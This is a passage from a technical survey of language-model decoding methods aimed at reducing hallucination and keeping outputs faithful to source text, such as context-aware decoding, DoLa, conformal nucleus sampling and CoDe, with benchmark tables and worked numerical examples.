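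Calculating this for every token during normal use would be far too slow. Troshin and colleagues instead calculated it in advance for problems that the model had solved correctly with greedy decoding. At up to 300 positions in each solution, they tried the most probable next tokens and generated the rest of the solution from each one. Trying ten tokens at each of 300 positions would require 3,000 completions for one solution. They then trained a linear classifier to predict risky positions from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that its layers compute for each token.

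The decoder takes the top token if the classifier predicts a high risk. Otherwise, it samples with min-p set to 0.1. The classifier adds little computation, and about 500 problems were enough to train it.

The tests used Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of school word problems and one set of elementary algebra competition problems. For each method, the researchers raised the temperature in steps and plotted accuracy against the variety of the correct solutions. The table gives the area under each curve, so a higher number means a better combination of accuracy and variety.

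| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Symbolic | Minerva Prealgebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| EDT | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Min-p | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Selective sampling | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.30 |

Selective sampling had the best score on all three, but the area includes high temperatures. At temperatures of 0.5 and below, selective sampling differed little from min-p, so it mainly benefits users who want unusually varied solutions.

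At a temperature of 1, the decoder chose greedily at about 2% of positions on GSM8K and 37% on the algebra problems. (The paper labels the values 0.02 and 0.37 as percentages, but they make sense only as fractions.) So the method can leave most of a text random on some tasks but has to restrict much of it on others.

The researchers also tested a switch based on entropy, similar to greedy-nucleus sampling. It did no better than EDT, and selective sampling beat both. But at positions where the top token was a number, high entropy did tend to coincide with high risk. This fits the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty about how to begin a sentence is harmless, but a number in a calculation usually has one correct value, so uncertainty about it suggests a possible error.

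The classifier was far from perfect. On the algebra problems, it labelled 85% of positions correctly and scored 0.78 on the scale where guessing scores 0.5. It was trained only on problems that greedy decoding had solved. If greedy decoding gets the answer wrong, $R(x)$ is 0 and the risk can't be positive, so sampling is never risky by this definition. The method is designed to preserve correct greedy answers and can't detect when the top token is wrong.

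Applying the method to biographies or medical advice would be much harder. A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, but a biography has no single answer, so someone would have to check the facts in thousands of alternative versions. A classifier trained on the algebra problems still beat min-p on word problems, so some of what it learned carried over between kinds of mathematics. However, each model needs its own classifier, and users of most commercial models have no access to the hidden states.

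### Comparing predictions with and without the source

A supplied document offers a more direct signal, because the decoder can check whether the document affects the next token. Chang, Reitter and colleagues (2023), in *KL-Divergence Guided Temperature Sampling*, lower the temperature where it does. (This is a different Chang from the lead author of the REAL sampling paper.)

The method runs the model twice at each step, with and without the source. If the probabilities are $P(v)$ with the source and $Q(v)$ without it, the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the source changes the prediction:

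$$D=\sum_v P(v)\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

It is zero when the two predictions are the same. The temperature is then

$$T=T_0\left(\frac12\right)^{D/\sigma}$$

so each increase of $\sigma$ in the divergence halves it.

Suppose an article gives someone's birthplace as Lyon. The model gives Lyon, Paris and Nice probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 with the article, and 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30 without it. The divergence between these distributions is about 1.76, so with $T_0=1$ and $\sigma=1$ the temperature falls to 0.30. This reduces the chance of a wrong city from 10% to about 0.01%. At a word such as "the", which the article hardly affects, the temperature stays near 1.

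But the divergence is also zero when the source doesn't contain the answer. If the article never mentions a birthplace, the two predictions may be identical, and the model samples a city at full temperature. The method therefore protects facts in the source but doesn't stop the model from adding claims that aren't there, which is how extrinsic hallucinations arise. It can also restrict harmless choices. The first words of a summary depend heavily on the article, so the divergence is high there even if several openings would work well.

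The paper reports better results than top-k and top-p on conversational question answering and summarisation. Zhang and colleagues found no such advantage over a fixed temperature when they tested the method against EDT. Their score combines quality and variety into a distance from the ideal, so lower is better:

| Method | Summarisation | Questions, QuAC | Questions, MS MARCO | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
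| Fixed temperature | 12.19 | 16.01 | 12.44 | 19.73 |
| KL-guided temperature | 12.18 | 16.15 | 12.66 | 19.94 |
| EDT | 11.61 | 16.24 | 12.15 | 19.60 |

This doesn't refute the original result, because the score measures word overlap with reference answers, while the method is meant to keep the output faithful to a source. Zhang and colleagues also changed the range of $\sigma$, since the original settings produced nearly identical outputs on their tasks.

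Running two copies of the model in parallel takes about twice the memory of running one. The user also has to specify which part of the input counts as evidence. GitVerse's *kl guided sampling* describes code in which the user marks the evidence tokens with negative numbers, and one of the two runs leaves those tokens out.

### Calibrating the cut-off itself

Top-p sampling at 0.9 can be expected to keep the right token 90% of the time only if the model's probabilities are accurate. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger (2023) tested this in *Conformal Nucleus Sampling* and adjusted $p$ so that the right token is kept at the intended rate.

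They used conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from a model's past errors. For each token $y_t$ in a collection of real text, it calculates how large $p$ would have to be for top-p to include that token:

$$s_t=\sum_{v:\,P_t(v)\ge P_t(y_t)}P_t(v)$$

It then sorts these $n$ scores in ascending order. To cover a desired share $c$ of tokens, it sets the new threshold $\hat q$ to the score at position $(n+1)c$, rounded up to a whole number.

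Suppose nine tokens have scores of 0.30, 0.42, 0.55, 0.70, 0.81, 0.90, 0.94, 0.97 and 0.99. For a promised rate of 80%, the formula picks the eighth score, because 10 × 0.8 = 8. The decoder has to use $p=0.97$ to include the true next token 80% of the time, so this model is overconfident.

The kept set is mathematically guaranteed to contain the true next token with a probability between $c$ and $c+1/(n+1)$. This guarantee is an average over all tokens, and it holds only if new tokens resemble the calibration tokens and the order of the tokens doesn't matter. Text violates the second condition because neighbouring words depend on one another. But Ravfogel and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the calibration with only one token per sentence, which largely removes that dependence.

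They calibrated OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, about 246,000 tokens. They reported the 350-million-parameter model in detail, dividing the tokens into ten equal groups by entropy and calculating a separate threshold for each. The model was overconfident in every group, most of all when its entropy was lowest. Larger models were slightly more overconfident than smaller ones.

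Correcting this overconfidence loosens the cut-off. To meet its guarantee, the method has to include tokens that ordinary top-p would exclude, particularly where the model seems most certain. That may suit a writer who wants to match the variety of human text, but it could make "Sydney" possible again after "The capital of Australia is".

The guarantee also does not ensure that the model's statements are true. It covers whether the set contains the "true" next token, meaning the one in the Wikipedia text, but not whether the sampler chooses it. If the set for a date of birth contains the correct year, 1943, along with 1942 and 1944, all with equal probabilities, two draws in three will still be wrong on average. Keeping the entire vocabulary would always include the true token but would prevent no errors.

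The guarantee weakens further when the model writes its own text, because later tokens then follow the model's words, including its mistakes, rather than Wikipedia text. In a test on 1,000 prompts, calibrated and ordinary top-p at 0.9 produced text of similar quality by two measures, neither of which checks facts. On MAUVE, which compares generated text with human text, calibrated top-p scored 0.933 and ordinary top-p 0.920. On BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, they scored 0.840 and 0.843.

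A guarantee about truth has to cover whole claims and allow the model not to answer. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) scores the claims in each response for factuality, calibrates a threshold on those scores, and includes an option to abstain. In experiments, it stayed close to the requested level of factuality and produced more useful responses than filtering claims out of finished text, especially where the claims depended on one another.

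## Can decoding be tied to the source text?

Developers can tie decoding to a source loosely, by raising the probability of tokens that the source makes more likely, or strictly, by blocking text that the source doesn't support. The loose methods help a model follow a document that contradicts what it learned in training, and they still help when tokens are sampled randomly. On newer models, however, they also turn some correct answers into wrong ones. Neither kind of method checks whether the source is true.

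### Raising the tokens that the source supports

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding. (This Shi is not the one who compared decoding methods on Llama 2.) Like KL-guided temperature, the method runs the model with and without the source at every step. If these runs give a token the probabilities $P(v)$ and $Q(v)$, the new probability is

$$P_\alpha(v)\;\propto\;P(v)\left(\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

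At $\alpha=0$ this is ordinary decoding. A higher $\alpha$ gives more weight to what the source changed.

In one of their examples, the question is how many World Cups Argentina has won, and the supplied document lists 1978, 1986 and 2022. LLaMA, whose training data were out of date, still answered two. Suppose that "Two" has a probability of 0.9 without the document and 0.6 with it, and "Three" has 0.1 without it and 0.4 with it. With $\alpha=1$, the weights are $0.6^2/0.9=0.4$ and $0.4^2/0.1=1.6$, so the probability of "Three" becomes 0.8. With $\alpha=0.5$, it becomes 0.62. Lowering the temperature, as the KL-guided method does, would have made the wrong answer more common, because "Two" was still more probable than "Three" with the document.

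Context-aware decoding, like the KL-guided method, can't stop a model from inventing a detail on which the source has no bearing.

Shi and colleagues sampled summaries with top-p at 0.9, with and without the correction, and scored them with FactKB, a classifier that estimates whether a summary agrees with its article. With $\alpha=0.5$, the score of the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA rose from 76.8 to 87.8 on CNN/DM and from 47.7 to 66.4 on XSum. FLAN-T5, the only instruction-tuned family in the test, gained less. Its 11-billion-parameter version rose from 90.4 to 93.1 on CNN/DM and from 29.8 to 35.0 on XSum. The researchers didn't include greedy summaries, so the results don't show whether corrected sampling is more faithful than plain greedy decoding.

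Shi and colleagues also used NQ-Swap, a test that replaces the answer in a Wikipedia passage with another name or date and counts only the replacement as correct. Under greedy decoding with $\alpha=1$, they raised LLaMA's accuracy from 9.6% to 37.7% and FLAN-T5's from 73.0% to 77.1%. With the original passages, FLAN-T5's accuracy fell from 85.5% to 82.5%. They attributed this drop to FLAN-T5's training, which included those questions, but later models show the same problem.

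### Newer models gain less and lose more

In *Accept or Repair*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with sampled answers from six post-trained models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and four sizes of Qwen3. (The lead author is not the Lee who introduced factual-nucleus sampling.) They used a temperature of 0.6 or 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8 or 0.9. The table shows how context-aware decoding changed the average score, in points, compared with ordinary sampling.

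| Strength α | Passages that contradict the model's knowledge | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| 0.5 | +5.9 | −0.1 |
| 1 | +7.8 | −2.1 |
| 2 | +8.0 | −7.7 |

The gains don't depend on greedy decoding. Averaged over both kinds of passage, context-aware decoding at $\alpha=1$ improved the sampled score from 67.5 to 70.3. In a separate greedy test on four models, it improved the score from 66.6 to 67.3. Two other models got worse overall even when sampling. OLMo 2 13B fell from 68.6 to 60.1, and Yi 1.5 9B fell from 67.9 to 64.2. For a developer whose passages rarely contradict the model, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 or less looks much safer than 1.

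Context-aware decoding's losses come from the same arithmetic as its gains, because the method penalises an answer for being one the model already knew. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) gives an example in which the question is who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. Llama 3.1 correctly answered Michael Gambon, both without a passage and with one that named him. Context-aware decoding changed the answer to Richard Harris, the first actor. Suppose Gambon had a probability of 0.97 without the passage and 0.80 with it, because the passage also mentions the first actor, and Harris had the rest. With $\alpha=1$, Harris's probability would rise to 0.67.

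Lee and colleagues found that, on ordinary passages, context-aware decoding made 12.2% of the correct answers wrong, compared with 2.7% for drawing a second plain sample. One passage said that a basketball team's longest winning streak was 111 games and also that the team held the two longest streaks. Plain sampling answered "111", while context-aware decoding answered "two".

Misleading passages caused larger losses. Tao and Agrawal wrote passages that mention a plausible wrong answer, such as a nearby year, without actually supporting it. They used greedy decoding and counted exact matches with the right answer:

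| Model | No passage | Misleading passage | Misleading passage, context-aware decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.4% | 36.2% | 11.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.0% | 36.4% | 26.6% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 36.2% | 34.2% | 19.8% |

Scoring by an AI judge that accepted other wordings led to a different conclusion about whether the passages did any harm under ordinary decoding. Context-aware decoding still scored lowest of the three set-ups for all three models.

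Tao and Agrawal's own method mostly chooses between the two runs. It uses the prediction made without the passage when the two runs agree and that prediction is confident. Otherwise, it normally uses the prediction made with the passage. It contrasts the two for only 1% to 2% of tokens, and leaving out the contrast made almost no difference. On the misleading passages, the method raised Llama 3.1 8B's score to 66.0%, but Tao and Agrawal had tuned its thresholds on questions of this kind. When Lee and colleagues tried it with sampling, it changed the average scores by 0.3 points or less.

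Lee and colleagues got better results by checking finished answers. Their procedure samples an ordinary answer and keeps it if its words occur in the passage. Otherwise, the procedure tries up to two contrastive replacements and applies the same check. This raised the average score by 12.5 points on contradicting passages and 2.3 on ordinary ones. The procedure processed 1.7 times as many tokens as plain sampling. Because the check matches words, it suits short answers and single sentences but not a long report.

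All these contrastive methods need the model's probabilities for every token. Tao and Agrawal couldn't test them on GPT-5.2 because OpenAI doesn't expose those probabilities. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) has the same limitation because it adds a bonus to the scores of tokens that the source supports.

### Correcting a summary only at uncertain steps

Van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, had earlier tried to limit the correction to the steps that need it. They assumed that an uncertain summariser falls back on words that are common in its training data. Their decoder therefore penalises common words, but only when the entropy $H$ reaches a threshold $\tau$:

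$$\text{score}(v)=\begin{cases}\log P(v) & \text{if } H<\tau\\[2pt] \log P(v)-\lambda\log Q(v) & \text{if } H\ge\tau\end{cases}$$

Here $Q(v)$ comes from a separate language model that is given the summary so far but not the article, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment. With $\lambda=1$, the second line is the pointwise mutual information between the article and the token, which measures how much more probable the article makes the token. Entropy was higher on average at the first token of a hallucination, as in Snel and Oh's later study.

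In tests using beam search on XSum, the effect on finished summaries was tiny. For BART, a classifier's estimate of factual consistency rose from 0.126 to 0.128, while FactCC fell from 0.232 to 0.227. For a weaker model trained from scratch, the classifier's estimate rose more (0.155 to 0.167) and FactCC fell more (0.221 to 0.193). Van der Poel and colleagues trust the first measure more because its classifier was trained on XSum, but they did not have people rate the summaries.

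In one of their examples, the correction introduced an error. The article reports that a driver killed a man on a motorbike after drinking "a couple of pints". With ordinary beam search, the weaker model correctly wrote that a man had died. With the correction, it wrote that the crash "killed a couple". The article makes the word "couple" more likely, though not in that sense, so mutual information may have favoured it.

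In *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2024) compare each token's probability with its usual probability in texts on the same topic, to target details that are typical of the topic but absent from the article. They report better faithfulness on XSum.

### Contrasting layers when there is no source

A similar contrast is possible without any document. A language model processes text through dozens of layers in sequence, and normally only the last one produces the token scores. DoLa, from Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, also computes a prediction from an earlier layer and favours tokens that gained probability in between. If $q_N$ is the final prediction and $q_M$ the earlier one, then

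$$P_{\text{DoLa}}(v)\;\propto\;\frac{q_N(v)}{q_M(v)}\quad\text{if } q_N(v)\ge 0.1\max_u q_N(u)$$

All other tokens get zero. At each step, the decoder picks the earlier layer whose prediction differs most from the final one.

The idea is that early layers supply words that fit the sentence and later ones add facts. When LLaMA is prompted for the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" is likely at every layer, while "Olympia" becomes likely only in the later ones. If Seattle has a probability of 0.5 at both an early and a later layer, and Olympia rises from 0.05 to 0.4, the ratios of later to early probability are 1 and 8, so Olympia gets 89% of the probability after normalization. The condition on the right is the min-p rule at 0.1. Without it, a nonsense token that rose from one in a billion to one in a million would have a ratio of 1,000 and rank above both cities.

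On TruthfulQA, DoLa raised the share of truthful answers from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA from 30.4% to 42.1%. For the 33-billion-parameter model, the share fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. Without DoLa, 38% of the larger model's answers were "I have no comment", which counts as truthful, and DoLa cut this to 8%. For example, its answer to a question about the effects of red shoes changed from "I have no comment" to a claim that they make it harder to hide. The paper's headline gain of 12 to 17 points is in a score that requires answers to be both truthful and informative, so part of it comes from fewer refusals.

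DoLa adds at most 8% to generation time, but Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't correct misinformation the model learned in training. It also strengthens the model's stored knowledge, which works against the source text when the two conflict. In a later test on NQ-Swap with Llama 2 7B, DoLa lowered accuracy from 26.3% to 21.4%.

### Hard constraints and missing summaries

*Don't Say What You Don't Know* (2022) takes a stricter approach, restricting beam search to content that the source appears to support. The system can return no summary if it finds no acceptable one, whereas ranking and lookahead always return their best candidate, even if every candidate is unfaithful.

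Refusing to answer reduces the number of articles that get a summary. Suppose 40 of 100 ordinary summaries contain a hallucination, and the system withholds 30 of these but also 15 of the 60 good ones. The hallucination rate among the remaining 55 falls from 40% to 18%, but 45 articles have no summary. A published error rate for such a system means little without the share of articles it summarised.

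Constraints can also require content. *Constrained Abstractive Summarization* (2020) forces beam search to include important words from the article. In some of its examples, this made a faithful summary unfaithful. Like a word-overlap score, a constraint on words can't detect when a summary misuses a name from the article. Requiring a word or banning the model's preferred wording can also make a sentence clumsy. The method generally worked better when people chose the required words.

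### Mixing memory and source in conversation

Staying close to the source has a different cost in a chat, where a reply that recites an encyclopedia passage is faithful but dull. Chenxu Yang led two studies of this problem. (This is not the Yang who measured the branching factor.)

*A Factuality and Diversity Reconciled Decoding Method for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents DoGe, which switches between running the model with the source and without it. DoGe measures the model's confidence by combining the top token's probability with the entropy. If the model is confident enough without the source, or less confident with it, DoGe samples from the run without the source, using top-p at 0.9. Otherwise it uses the run with the source and picks among the top four tokens without randomness, favouring those most closely connected to the source.

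The table shows results for Llama 2-Chat 7B on Wizard of Wikipedia. The Critic classifier judged faithfulness, and GPT-4 judged 200 of the replies for truth.

| Method | Faithful to the source | True | Distinct two-token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 31.5% | 87.0% | 40.3% |
| Beam search | 42.8% | 87.5% | 41.9% |
| Top-p | 25.3% | 81.5% | 44.6% |
| Factual-nucleus | 26.4% | 84.0% | 43.1% |
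| DoGe | 43.9% | 87.5% | 49.6% |

DoGe's replies were more varied and far more faithful than those from either sampling method. Its lead over top-p in truthfulness could be due to chance here, but it was larger and clearer on FaithDial (91.0% against 79.5%). Beam search was nearly as faithful as DoGe and scored higher on a set of conversations about films (39.9% against 37.4%). DoGe's main advantage over beam search is therefore the variety of its replies.

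DoGe's switching rule has a weakness in cases like the World Cup question. The document lowers the model's confidence (the top probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6), so DoGe would ignore the document. Top-p at 0.9 would then keep only "Two", so the model would give the outdated answer every time.

CoDe, from Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, blends the two predictions at every step:

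$$P_{\text{CoDe}}(v)\;\propto\;P(v)^{w}\,Q(v)^{1-w}$$

The weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1 and rises when the two runs disagree or the run with the source is more confident. CoDe's blend of the two runs moves the prediction back towards the model's memory, while context-aware decoding moves it further away than the source alone does. In the World Cup example, $w=0.5$ gives "Two" a probability of 79%. To offset this, CoDe re-ranks the leading tokens by their similarity to the source and the attention the model gives the source, then takes the top one. Without the re-ranking, Llama 2 was less faithful than under greedy decoding on one of the paper's main measures.

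That measure is the share of replies that HalluJudge, a language model built to detect hallucinations in dialogue, considers faithful. These are the results on FaithDial:

| Model | Top-k | Greedy | Context-aware | CoDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 75.3% | 86.9% | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.0% | 89.8% | 91.2% | 91.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.5% | 92.2% | 93.3% | 94.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 85.4% | 90.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
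| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.7% | 91.2% | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.6% | 91.9% | 91.9% | 92.6% |

CoDe was 15.5 points better than top-k sampling for Llama 2, but only 1 point better for Qwen2.5 14B. This fits the evidence that sampling does less harm in newer and larger models, which leaves less for a special decoder to correct.

CoDe was barely more faithful than context-aware decoding, but its replies were better as conversation. When people compared replies by Llama 2, they preferred CoDe's for creativity 5.5 times as often. In one example, the user asked about Madonna's famous songs. The reply from context-aware decoding began to repeat the supplied passage about albums, while CoDe's included "Of course!" and a question about which the user liked most. However, CoDe's reply also named mostly albums. Yang and colleagues designed CoDe to work without random draws, so it would not produce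 several different replies to the same message, and its variety is in the wording of each reply.

### When the source is wrong

Decoding that is faithful to the source repeats the source's errors. In an NQ-Swap example from Lee and colleagues, the altered passage said that most of Ireland left the United Kingdom in 1971. The test scored context-aware decoding as correct for producing 1971 and plain sampling as wrong for producing 1922, the true date.

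Much of the reported gain from context-aware decoding comes from tests like this, which measure whether a model follows a passage. Following the passage is right when the document is newer than the model, as with Argentina's third World Cup, or when a company's own records differ from public information. But the formula favours the document's answer even when it is a misprint. If the document had wrongly credited Argentina with a third title, the same calculation would have raised the probability of the false answer from 40% to 80%.

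The DoGe paper states as a theorem that a faithful reply must be factual, but this holds only if the source is true. Yang and colleagues warn that DoGe is likely to generate misinformation from a false source, and advise users to verify the source first. Users still need to do this when finished answers are checked against the passage, because a word match would accept "1971" if it appeared there, even if the date were wrong.
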